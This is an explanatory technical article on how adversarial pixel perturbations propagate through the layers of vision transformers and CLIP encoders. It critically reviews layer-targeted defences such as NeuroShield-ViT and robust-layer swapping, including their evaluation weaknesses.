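# Where adversarial distortion travels in vision transformers and image-text encoders, and why some defences target particular layers

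## How an image passes through a vision transformer, and how an attack distorts it

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err. In images the change is usually too faint to notice, since each pixel value moves by only a few steps on its scale of 0 to 255, yet it can turn a correct classification into a badly wrong one. Researchers have studied this weakness for more than a decade, first in convolutional networks and later in vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts an image into patches and passes them, as a sequence of tokens, through repeated blocks. It can serve as the image encoder in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and many chatbots that accept pictures take their image features from CLIP.

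An adversarial perturbation changes the input pixels, which alters what every block computes and, in turn, the model's output. Feature distortion at a layer is the difference between the model's internal representations of the clean and perturbed inputs at that layer. If researchers knew which layers had the most distortion, they could defend only those layers, which might take less compute than retraining the whole model and preserve more of its accuracy on clean inputs. Several groups have tried to identify these layers and reached different answers. Their measurements can all be sound and still disagree because of how the network is built.

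### One image, twelve blocks

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer in three sizes. The smallest, ViT-Base, has 12 blocks. Give it a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels, and it cuts the picture into squares of 16×16 pixels, which makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. The patch embedding, the first operation of the network, multiplies every patch by the same learned matrix E and so turns it into a vector of 768 numbers. (The two lengths agree by coincidence. ViT-Large turns the same patch into 1,024 numbers.)

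The model adds one more vector, the class token, to these 196. The class token starts from the same learned values for every image, and its final value summarises the image for classification. The model then adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens, because attention alone does not account for where a patch was in the image. The result is a table of 197 rows and 768 columns, which keeps this shape as it passes through the blocks.

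Each block changes that table in two steps. If z is the table on entry, then

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

output = z′ + FeedForward(LN(z′))

where LN is layer normalisation: it subtracts each token's mean, divides by the token's standard deviation, and rescales the result with learned parameters.

Attention mixes information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns each token's 197 scores into positive weights that add up to one. The token then receives the average of all the value vectors under those weights. Stack the queries, keys and values into matrices Q, K and V, write d for the length of a query, and the whole operation is

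Attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

ViT-Base runs twelve such computations, or heads, in parallel in every block, each with d = 64, and combines their results with one more matrix. The feed-forward step then widens each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it back to 768. This step processes each token separately, so a disturbance in one corner of the image can reach the other tokens only through attention.

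The plus signs in the two equations mean that each step adds a correction to the table instead of replacing it. This is called a residual connection, and whatever was in the table before stays there unless the correction cancels it. After block 12, the model normalises the class token once more, and a linear layer converts it into one score per class.

### CLIP and the chatbots that use it

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder that turn a picture and a sentence into vectors of the same length. It has no fixed list of classes. CLIP's designers trained both encoders together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch, training raises the cosine similarity of every true pair and lowers that of every mismatched one. The text encoder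 is a transformer, with 12 blocks and a width of 512 in the base version. The designers tried both convolutional networks and vision transformers as the image encoder, and the studies of layers concern the transformers.

To classify a picture x into one of K classes, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog". With φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and t(k) for the sentence about class k, the prediction is

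the k that maximises cos(φ(x), ψ(t(k))), where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training examples for the classes. The K text vectors depend only on the sentences, so a program can compute them once, store them, and use them like the weights of a linear classifier. An attacker who can change only the picture cannot change these vectors, so the attack succeeds by turning φ(x) away from the correct text vector and towards a wrong one. Changing the length of φ(x) has no effect, because the formula divides by it.

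Feature length does matter in a large vision-language model (LVLM), a language model that receives features from an image encoder and answers in text. The language model receives the features without the division by length, so changes in their length can affect it as well as changes in their direction. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust CLIP* that most LVLMs keep the image encoder frozen during training and learn only the connection to the language model, for example a projection layer. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, two widely studied LVLMs, both use CLIP's ViT-L/14, a 24-block encoder with patches of 14×14 pixels.

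### Budgets, attacks and adversarial training

An attack needs a limit, or the attacker could paste in a different picture. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to each pixel value, as a fraction of 255. At ε = 4/255, all 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image may change at once, each by at most four steps out of 255. Very small budgets are enough against an undefended model. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a perturbation of 1/255 cut CLIP's accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0% on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, and from 85.7% to 14.7% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects.

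Those figures come from projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack since Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it. PGD repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L) )

Here L is the model's loss on the correct label, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π clips any value outside the budget. Attacks typically take ten to a hundred steps.

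Clean accuracy is accuracy on unchanged inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on perturbed inputs. Robust accuracy measured with PGD alone can overestimate a model's robustness but not underestimate it, because PGD can miss harmful perturbations that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that two frequent causes of failure are PGD's fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero when a model is very confident. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it can make the gradient round to exactly zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

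Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. A short PGD run can greatly overstate robustness. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) tested a ViT-Base trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, at a budget of 2/255. The model's accuracy was 27.47% under four-step PGD and 2.10% under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of a particular defence, is an even harder test than AutoAttack, which runs the same way against every model.

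On the defence side, Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of the average of ( max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The attack solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed perturbation δ that most raises the loss on image x with label y. Training solves the outer minimum by choosing weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the model trains on the images it returns. Adversarial fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

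Two versions for CLIP appear often in the literature. TeCoA, from 2023, fine-tunes the image encoder so that a perturbed ImageNet picture still has its highest cosine similarity with the text vector of its own class. Schlarmann and colleagues attribute TeCoA's large losses of clean accuracy on other datasets to its reliance on ImageNet's fixed set of class names. Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or text. It minimises the squared distance between the new encoder's output for the perturbed picture and the original encoder's output for the clean one. On the cat and dog breeds in Fu and Zhang's comparison, FARE had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA (79.4% against 62.1%) but lower robust accuracy (31.1% against 38.4%).

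Both are now mainly of historical interest, although *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still includes them among its baselines. TeCoA also refers to more than one training recipe. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the original training used two PGD steps at 1/255, but it adopts Schlarmann and colleagues' stronger ten-step settings. Two papers can therefore correctly report quite different numbers for "TeCoA".

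### How distortion moves from block to block

Write h(l)(x) for the token table after l blocks when the input is x. The distortion at layer l is

Δh(l) = h(l)(x + δ) − h(l)(x)

The patch embedding is linear, so each patch's initial distortion is exactly its share of δ multiplied by E. The position vectors cancel in the subtraction. The class token's initial distortion is zero because the token starts with the same values for every picture. Any later distortion in it must come from the patches through attention. A graph of class-token distortion therefore starts at zero for any attack, and some of the rise over the first blocks is due to the architecture alone.

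From there on, the residual connections set the pattern. Let F stand for everything that a block adds to the table, attention and feed-forward together, so that h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)). Subtract the clean run from the perturbed one:

Δh(l+1) = Δh(l) + F(h(l) + Δh(l)) − F(h(l))

For a small distortion, the last two terms come to roughly J(l)Δh(l), where J(l) is the block's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that records how strongly each number in F's output responds to each number in its input. That gives

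Δh(l+1) ≈ (I + J(l)) Δh(l)

The identity matrix I is the residual connection, which passes the old distortion on untouched. J(l) is what the block contributes.

Suppose that in every block J(l) returns the distortion itself at a fifth of its size. The distortion then grows by a factor of 1.2 per block, or about 9 over 12 blocks. If J(l) instead returns a fifth of the distortion with the sign reversed, 12 blocks shrink it to about 7% of its original size. If J(l) returns a vector a fifth as long as the distortion and at right angles to it, each block barely changes the distortion's length but turns it by about 11 degrees. Turning can be the most harmful of the three effects, because a classifier's output depends only on certain directions. A distortion that has been harmless for six blocks can rotate into one of those directions while barely growing.

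The final distortion is roughly the product of all the (I + J(l)) applied to Δh(0). PGD computes its gradient from the same matrices, transposed and applied in reverse order, so it finds perturbations that the chain of blocks transmits especially well, unlike random noise within the same budget.

The approximation weakens as the distortion grows, because J(l) describes the block only near the clean input. By the late blocks of a successful attack, Δh(l) may be comparable in size to h(l), and the Jacobian at the clean input then predicts the distortion poorly. Averaging the Jacobian along the straight line from the clean to the perturbed table makes the formula exact again, but this requires knowing the perturbed table. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of each token's values, so a distortion of fixed size has less effect on the next step in a token whose values are large. The length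 of Δh(l) therefore means little unless it is compared with the length of h(l).

Yudin and colleagues write out the Jacobian of attention in full, and it has two parts. The first describes how distorted value vectors pass from token to token when the attention weights are held fixed. The second describes how changes in the queries and keys shift the weights, so that tokens draw on different parts of the image. A defence that stabilises the attention weights addresses only the second part.

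### What the Lipschitz theorem does and does not imply

The Lipschitz constant of a step is the most by which the step can multiply the size of a distortion. Formally, it is the smallest number C for which ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ C‖u − v‖ holds for every pair of inputs u and v. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that a residual step of the form x + φ(x) has a constant of at most 1 + Lip(φ), and that multiplying the limits for successive steps gives a limit for the whole network. After many steps, this limit is too large to be informative. ViT-Base has 24 residual steps, two per block, and if φ had a constant of 1 in each, the limit for the whole network would be 2 to the power 24, or nearly 17 million.

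Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, in any of the usual norms. Their proof uses a token whose vector is zero. All its scores are zero, so it attends equally to every token and receives their plain average. A slight change to this token shifts the weights towards some of the tokens. How far the average then moves depends on how widely the other tokens are spread out, and that spread has no limit if the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

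Pixel values in real images lie between 0 and 1, so the inputs are bounded. Kim and colleagues point out that any continuously differentiable function, including dot-product attention, has a finite Lipschitz constant on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The theorem therefore does not show that a vision transformer can react without limit to a small change in a photograph. It also does not single out any layer as the weak one, since it applies equally to the attention step of every block. However, Kim and colleagues add that the constant on a bounded set may still be very large, and that the relevant set differs from layer to layer because it depends on the weights of all earlier layers.

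In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) observe that layer normalisation confines the tokens entering attention to a bounded region whose size depends only on the normalisation's own parameters. They proved that on such a region, attention's Lipschitz constant is at most the square root of the number of tokens, about 14 for 197 tokens, multiplied by a factor that depends on the weights and the size of the region. They also measured two language models, BERT and GPT-2. On ordinary text, the sensitivity grew more slowly, like the fourth root of the number of tokens. It reached the square-root rate only on inputs that they had built for the purpose and fed directly into the attention layer. Someone who attacks an image has less control, because they must work through the pixels and stay within the budget.

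Yudin and colleagues tie the limit to the attention weights on a particular picture. The part of their bound that depends on shifting weights nearly vanishes when a token attends almost wholly to one other token, or evenly to all of them. It is greatest when the attention splits equally between two. When they trained models with a penalty on this quantity, the whole network's sensitivity fell considerably, but robustness improved much less. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under four-step PGD at 4/255 rose from 13.11% to 18.90%, while accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 rose only from 2.10% to 3.62%. Lower sensitivity around clean pictures evidently helps a little, but these results are no reason to think that attackers mainly exploit attention's Lipschitz constant.

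### Measuring distortion, and four questions about it

To measure the distortion that actually occurs, rather than bound what could occur, researchers run the clean and perturbed pictures through the model and compare their representations at each layer. They most often use cosine similarity, which CLIP also uses for classification. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Cosine similarity ignores changes in length and can make a dangerous change look trivial. For example, if a vector has length 10 and the attack adds a component of length 1 at right angles to it, the similarity is still 0.995, although that component may be enough to cross the boundary between two classes.

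Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of representations instead of single pairs. Put the clean representations of many pictures into the rows of a matrix X and the perturbed ones into the rows of Y, and subtract the mean from each column. The linear version is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when pictures that resembled one another before the attack still do so afterwards. What CKA misses is any change that all the pictures share. If an attack moved every representation by the same vector, or rotated them all together, CKA would stay at exactly 1 while a classifier with fixed weights could get every answer wrong.

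Even with a perfect measure, "which layer carries the distortion" could mean at least four things, and each calls for a different experiment.

- Where is the distortion largest? Attack the model in the ordinary way, then compare clean and perturbed representations at every layer.
- Where does an attacker gain most by aiming? Compute a separate perturbation for each layer, one that pushes that layer's representation as far as the budget permits, and see which does the most damage to the final answer.
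- Where does a repair work? Correct the representation at one depth, leave the other layers alone, and count how many answers come right again.
- Where does a robust model differ from an ordinary one? Compare an adversarially fine-tuned model with the original layer by layer, or transplant layers from one into the other.

The answers can differ, if only because a late block can show a large Δh(l) that earlier blocks produced. For example, in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) found the sharpest divergence in the last three blocks of a 12-block ViT-Base but proposed making the repair in the early ones.

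## Tracing the distortion through a 12-layer image classifier

Islam and colleagues based their case for early repair on a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet. They made a perturbed copy of each of 500 ImageNet images, five from each of 100 classes, and compared the clean and perturbed runs at the class token, at the patch tokens and in individual neurons. They number the blocks from 0 to 11, so their "layer 0" is the first block.

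### An attack that copies another picture's representation

The attack behind the 500 pairs uses no class labels. For each picture x, the researchers chose a second picture t at random and looked for a faint perturbation δ that would bring x's final class token close to t's. The method comes from earlier work by the same group at Florida State University. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, wrote its loss as

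L(δ) = ½ ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖²

where f is the model's final representation. Gradient descent lowers this loss by changing the pixels. The gradient is roughly Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(t)), where J is the Jacobian of the whole encoder, so each step translates the remaining gap between the two representations back into pixel changes.

Salman and colleagues used the method on ImageBind, a multimodal model built on CLIP, and report that it worked on every image they tried. It could give two pictures that looked the same very different representations, and two unrelated pictures nearly identical ones. This is possible partly because ViT-Base takes 150,528 pixel values as input but passes the classifier a class token of only 768 numbers. For any picture, there are therefore at least 149,760 independent directions in which small pixel changes leave the token unaltered, to a first approximation. The token changes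 very quickly along some of the few remaining directions, and the attack exploits those.

Islam and colleagues call the attack iterative gradient-based optimisation (IGO). It has no per-pixel budget. In their tests of the defence, it ran for at most 2,000 steps, stopping earlier if the final representation reached a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the target and the perturbed picture lay within a Euclidean distance of 36 from the original. The paper does not give the scale of the pixel values. A distance of 36 spread evenly over the picture would change each value by about 24/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1, but by less than a tenth of one intensity level if they run from 0 to 255. This makes IGO hard to compare with attacks that have a stated ε.

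### From the class token to single neurons

In layers 0 to 2, the perturbed image's class token stays close to the original's. The two gradually drift apart in layers 3 to 8. In layers 9 to 11, their similarity falls sharply, and the perturbed image's token approaches the target's.

The set-up largely determines both ends of this curve, because class-token distortion always starts at zero and the attack is optimised to make the final token match the target. The path between them is the informative part, and most of the turn happens in the last quarter of the network.

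Uneven growth also appears in convolutional networks. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured the squared change at each layer and divided it by the change at the layer before. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, the largest ratio made up on average about 70% of the sum of the ratios. Yun and colleagues say the pattern depends on the setting, and none of the 12 combinations includes a vision transformer.

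Islam and colleagues measured the patch tokens at three points in each block: the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the residual sum at the end of the block. In layers 0 to 2, between 80% and 100% of the patch vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their clean counterparts at all three points. In the middle layers, the feed-forward outputs diverged most. In the last layers, the attention outputs also diverged strongly, while the residual sums remained much more similar to the clean ones.

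Residual connections preserve some of the original information by construction, as Islam and colleagues suggest, but the remaining distortion can still do harm. Suppose that, for both the clean and the perturbed picture, a block adds a correction of length 2 to the same token of length 10. If the token and the two corrections are all at right angles to one another, the corrections have a cosine similarity of 0, but the sums have a similarity of 0.96. A heatmap of cosine similarities would then show a heavily distorted attention output beside a nearly intact residual sum.

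The third analysis concerns neurons, meaning the individual numbers that a component computes for each token. Islam and colleagues gave neuron j an importance score

I(j) = Σᵢ a(i,j) · g(i,j)

where a(i,j) is the neuron's activation on patch i, and g(i,j) is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The product estimates how much the output would fall if the activation were zero. The researchers listed the top p% of neurons for the clean picture and for the perturbed one, and called those that appeared only on the perturbed list "adversarial neurons". For example, the widened part of a feed-forward step has 3,072 neurons, so its top 0.5% contains 15. If nine of these are also on the clean list, six count as adversarial.

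Few neurons qualified in layers 0 to 2 at any value of p. The share rose to 30–40% in the middle layers with p at 1% or more, and peaked at 60–70% in the late layers with p at 2%. The paper does not define what these percentages measure. They must refer either to the selected neurons or to lists pooled over many patches, since a p of 2% would limit a single patch to 2% of all neurons. The spread started earlier and went further in the feed-forward components than in attention.

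The figure dropped steeply in the last one or two layers. Islam and colleagues attribute this to the model's growing focus on class-specific features, and perhaps also to the stabilising effect of normalisation and residual connections. A simpler explanation for the last block is that the classifier reads only the class token, so nothing in the patch tokens can affect the output after the final attention step. If g is the gradient of a class score, it is therefore exactly zero for every patch in the final feed-forward step, however distorted those patches are. This makes the drop weak evidence that the distortion subsides, especially since the class token diverges most in these same layers.

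### How NeuroShield-ViT works

Islam and colleagues reasoned that late divergence grows out of small early changes, so a defence should act before they spread. NeuroShield-ViT does this without retraining the network:

1. Attack a set of calibration pictures, keeping each clean picture together with its perturbed copy.
2. Compute the importance score of every neuron for both pictures in a pair.
3. Select the top p% of neurons for each picture.
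4. In every chosen layer and component, keep the neurons that are on the perturbed list but not on the clean one.
5. When a new picture arrives, multiply the activations of the stored neurons by a coefficient α below 0.5, finish the forward pass and read off the class.

The list is fixed after calibration, so clean and attacked images receive the same treatment. In the main experiments, the researchers used a quarter of a 200-pair calibration set. They set p to 0.5% and α to 0.1, so the selected neurons kept a tenth of their usual activation.

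The best α depends on the length of the list. With 5% of the calibration set and p at 0.5%, ViT-Base reached 65.0% accuracy when the selected neurons were set to zero and 16.0% when they kept half their activation. With the whole calibration set and p at 2%, zeroing gave 28.0% and halving gave 74.0%, the highest figure in the sweep. A long list evidently includes neurons that the classifier needs.

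### Results, and what happened when only some layers were treated

The main tests cover two sizes of ViT and two of DeiT, a variant with much the same architecture and a different training recipe. Besides IGO and PGD with 20 or 100 steps, Islam and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy changed as follows when they added the defence:

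| Model | Clean | FGSM | IGO | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 88.0 → 85.7% | 68.0 → 72.3% | 0 → 71.6% | 20.2 → 70.3% | 11.7 → 71.3% |
| ViT-S | 81.5 → 71.0% | 54.2 → 53.2% | 0 → 24.0% | 11.3 → 40.7% | 1.0 → 33.0% |
| DeiT-B | 79.0 → 72.7% | 68.0 → 68.0% | 2.4 → 64.3% | 24.1 → 44.2% | 10.0 → 52.3% |
| DeiT-S | 84.7 → 78.1% | 62.0 → 62.0% | 0 → 62.7% | 10.1 → 60.3% | 6.2 → 60.4% |

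The defence worked best on ViT-B, which lost 2.3 points of clean accuracy, while ViT-S lost 10.5 and gained much less accuracy under attack. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the defended ViT-B reached 77.8% under IGO. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD-100 rose from 23% to 50%.

The neuron list also worked for classes outside the calibration set. When the researchers used Imagenette pairs to choose the neurons and tested on the 100-class subset, ViT-B scored 71.0% under IGO and 60.0% under PGD-100. Both sets come from ImageNet, which the model was trained on, so this is a modest test of generalisation.

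The most direct evidence about layers comes from an ablation in which Islam and colleagues treated only part of the network. They first worked backwards from the last layer, adding one layer at a time. Accuracy stayed near zero while they treated only the last layers, and rose substantially once the treatment covered layers 3 to 11. When they started from the first layer instead, treating layer 0 alone was enough for high accuracy, and adding later layers changed little.

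The failure of late treatment is consistent with the residual equation. By layer 9, the table of tokens already holds the distortion from all earlier blocks, and shrinking a few of the numbers that layers 9 to 11 add does not remove it. The success of treating layer 0 is harder to interpret. It may work because a small group of early neurons carries the attack, or because the perturbation fits the original network so closely that almost any strong change to the first block would spoil it.

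Changes in early layers do have unusually large effects. *Later Is Better* (2026), a study of ways to save computation by removing tokens, measured how strongly the 12-layer DeiT-S amplifies disturbances introduced at different depths. Amplification was highest for early layers and fell almost steadily with depth, on clean images and on every type of corrupted image tested. The upper limit on amplification is a product with one factor for each remaining layer. If every factor rises by a tenth, the limit for a disturbance leaving layer 0 is multiplied by 1.1¹¹, or nearly three, while the limit for one leaving layer 11 stays the same because no layers remain. Suppressing neurons in layer 0 is itself a disturbance, so it can change the final answer a great deal whether or not the right neurons are suppressed.

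### Did the choice of neurons matter?

A direct test would suppress the same number of randomly chosen neurons in layer 0. Islam and colleagues report no such control, but one of their baselines, randomised smoothing, comes close. It adds Gaussian noise to the input without using any information about the attack, and it raised ViT-B's accuracy under IGO from 0 to 45.8%. Random noise was evidently enough to disrupt a large share of the IGO perturbations. NeuroShield-ViT's further gain, to 71.6%, could come from choosing the right neurons or from a more effective kind of disruption.

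There is some evidence that a small early change may not undo an attack, and that a later one can work better. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) attacked 10,000 pictures on a 12-layer CLIP encoder, with a budget of about 5/255. They then replaced the activations at one layer with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features. This restored the right answer for only 2% of the pictures at layer 2, compared with 11% at layer 11. The layer 2 reconstruction kept 99% of clean accuracy, so it was a much milder change than cutting selected activations to a tenth. The paper also presents these results as preliminary.

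*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) did include a random control, for a related defence on adversarially trained convolutional networks. The method ranks the neurons in one layer by their importance to each class, then suppresses those that matter little to the class the model first predicts. On CIFAR-10, one of the networks had a worst-case accuracy of 56.12% without the defence and 56.15% when the neurons to keep were chosen at random. The two ranking methods raised it to 57.46% and 57.88%, so choosing neurons by importance helped, but by less than two percentage points.

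Kulkarni and Weng also found that masking worked better in deep layers, because masking shallow ones damaged the features that later layers depend on. This is the opposite of the NeuroShield-ViT ablation result. Neither result refutes the other, because the two methods select neurons differently and a convolutional network hardened during training may respond differently from an ordinary ViT. But the success of layer 0 in one ViT does not establish a general rule about where to suppress neurons.

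### How strong the attacks were

NeuroShield-ViT multiplies a fixed set of activations by a constant. An attacker who knew the set could run ordinary PGD through the modified network. Islam and colleagues report no such adaptive attack. They also do not state whether they computed the FGSM and PGD perturbations on the defended or the undefended model, or what ε they used for either attack.

The results show signs of gradient masking, in which a defence disrupts the gradients and leaves an iterative attack stuck. PGD-100 searches for longer than PGD-20 and, as expected, did more harm to the undefended models in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but with the defence it did less harm in six of the eight. On Imagenette, the defended ViT-B scored 72.3% under the hundred steps of PGD-100 but only 60.0% under FGSM, which takes a single step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of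 Security* (2018) lists this pattern among the signs of masking, and Islam and colleagues mention masking as a possible reason for their weak results against FGSM.

Another explanation is that they made the perturbations on the undefended network and reused them on the defended one. Perturbations made in a hundred steps would then fit the undefended network more closely than those made in one step, and might transfer less well. Under either explanation, the 71.3% under PGD-100 probably overstates how well the defended model would do against a direct attack.

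The researchers identified the neurons using pictures they had already attacked, but the paper does not specify whether the calibration pairs for the PGD tests were made with PGD or IGO. If they were made with PGD, the gains show only that the defence works against the attack used to calibrate it.

Islam and colleagues generated perturbed versions of only 200 pictures per dataset, so an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The gains under IGO and PGD are far larger than that, but ViT-B's 4.3-point gain under FGSM is within the margin. With exactly 200 pictures, every accuracy would be a multiple of 0.5%, but many of the reported figures are not. The number of pictures must have varied, or the figures must be averages over several runs.

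The comparison with adversarial training is weak evidence about that method, because the model was trained on so few images. It scored 5.0% under IGO and 27.5% under PGD on the ImageNet subset after 20 epochs on only the 200 calibration pairs. Adversarial training ordinarily uses the full training set, which for ImageNet is more than a million images. The comparison table also labels two ImageNet figures, 20.2% and 70.3%, as PGD-100, while the main results list them as PGD-20.

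### Stated limits and later work

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a list of neurons drawn up in advance may not suit new kinds of attack, and propose identifying the neurons dynamically. A small experiment on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, partly supports this concern. In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu replaced each neuron's activation in the perturbed run, one at a time, with its value from the clean run. For each of 256 pictures, one neuron stood out, and restoring it recovered about a fifth of the lost margin between the right and wrong classes. But this neuron varied between pictures, with 184 different ones in all. Even when Rathi and Yu used the same clean picture and changed only the attack's target class, they found 54. Most were in the last 15 layers. NeuroShield-ViT suppresses many neurons at once and may not need the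 single most influential one, but these results make a short universal list of adversarial neurons less plausible.

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of NeuroShield-ViT. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) applies the same representation-matching procedure to medical images but does not test the defence.

The closest later study of the same architecture concerns blur and noise instead of attacks. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-Base on corrupted pictures, then applied its final classifier to the class token after every layer to see when the right answer emerged. On heavily corrupted pictures, the models trained on the strongest corruption performed about the same as the others in the early layers and began to outperform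 them in the middle-to-late layers. Gao and colleagues suggest that the improvement may originate in those layers, but they did not test this by intervening on them.

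## Moving robust layers into CLIP one at a time, and the early-layer defence that followed

Unlike Gao and colleagues, who only observed their fine-tuned networks, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, moved parts of an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP image encoder into an ordinary one, starting at the input. They measured how much robustness each part added. Nearly all of it came with the patch embedding and the attention step of the first block. They concluded that robustness is concentrated in the shallow layers and built a defence, R-Adapt, that slightly blurs the image and overrides the first attention step.

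Their experiment shows which layers account for the difference between a robust model and an ordinary one, but an attack may do its damage in other layers. The result also depends on how they computed the attacks, and their published numbers give reason to doubt that they attacked the hybrid models directly.

### Which layers adversarial fine-tuning changes

The robust encoders were versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet with FARE or TeCoA for two epochs at a budget of 4/255. Nie and colleagues do not state the encoder's size for these tests, but it was almost certainly ViT-L/14. Undefended CLIP averages 69.8% on their 16 datasets, which matches the average of the ViT-L/14 scores in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group.

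Nie and colleagues first used CKA to compare representations in the first 12 blocks of ordinary CLIP and robust fine-tuned versions. The first block of the robust models had little similarity to any layer of ordinary CLIP. Ordinary CLIP's early blocks were more similar to roughly the third to sixth blocks of the robust models than to the earliest ones. They infer that fine-tuning delays the extraction of edges and textures by a few blocks and gives the first block a different function.

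CKA shows that the first block changed, but not that the change made the model robust. The replacement experiment addresses that.

### Swapping in robust modules from the input upwards

Nie and colleagues started with ordinary CLIP and replaced its patch embedding with FARE's. They then replaced the first attention step and continued through the network one step at a time, keeping every earlier replacement. After each swap they measured accuracy at 4/255 under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

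On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, ordinary CLIP scored 0%. Swapping in FARE's patch embedding raised the score to 55.0%, and adding FARE's first attention step raised it to 80.7%. The remaining swaps added little. Scores followed the same pattern with TeCoA's weights, and on the image datasets Caltech101, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10.

The 80.7% is surprising because almost all of the hybrid is ordinary CLIP. Its later blocks had no adversarial training and should amplify any suitable distortion that reaches them. If an attacker who could see the hybrid's weights still failed on four pictures in five, the two robust parts must be removing nearly everything that the later blocks could amplify.

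The order of the swaps also affects which layers appear to provide the protection. Every series began at the input, so accuracy had levelled off before any deep layer was swapped. A robust tenth block might provide a good deal of protection by itself, but this experiment would not show it. Swapping from the output downwards, or replacing one module at a time, would help to test this, but Nie and colleagues report neither.

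On ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning, swapping the early layers raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. On Flowers102, Food101 and StanfordCars, which the fine-tuning had not covered, both clean and robust accuracy declined as the swaps went deeper. Nie and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting, because the deep layers combine visual features into meanings and adversarial fine-tuning ties those meanings to ImageNet's classes. They concluded that a defence should keep CLIP's original deep layers and change only the start of the network.

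### A patch embedding that blurs, and attention that barely depends on the picture

The patch embedding is a convolution whose kernels are as large as a patch. The Fourier transform of a kernel gives its response to patterns of different fineness, from smooth shading (low frequencies) to pixel-by-pixel alternation (high frequencies). Nie and colleagues subtracted one model's response from the other's:

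ΔS(u,v) = |F(W_FARE)(u,v)| − |F(W_CLIP)(u,v)|

where W stands for the kernels, F for the Fourier transform, and u and v for the vertical and horizontal frequency. The difference was positive at low frequencies and close to zero or negative at high ones, so FARE's embedding behaves more like a low-pass filter than the original does. Since the embedding is linear, this affects the distortion immediately. A perturbation made of fine patterns produces a smaller distortion before the first block has done anything.

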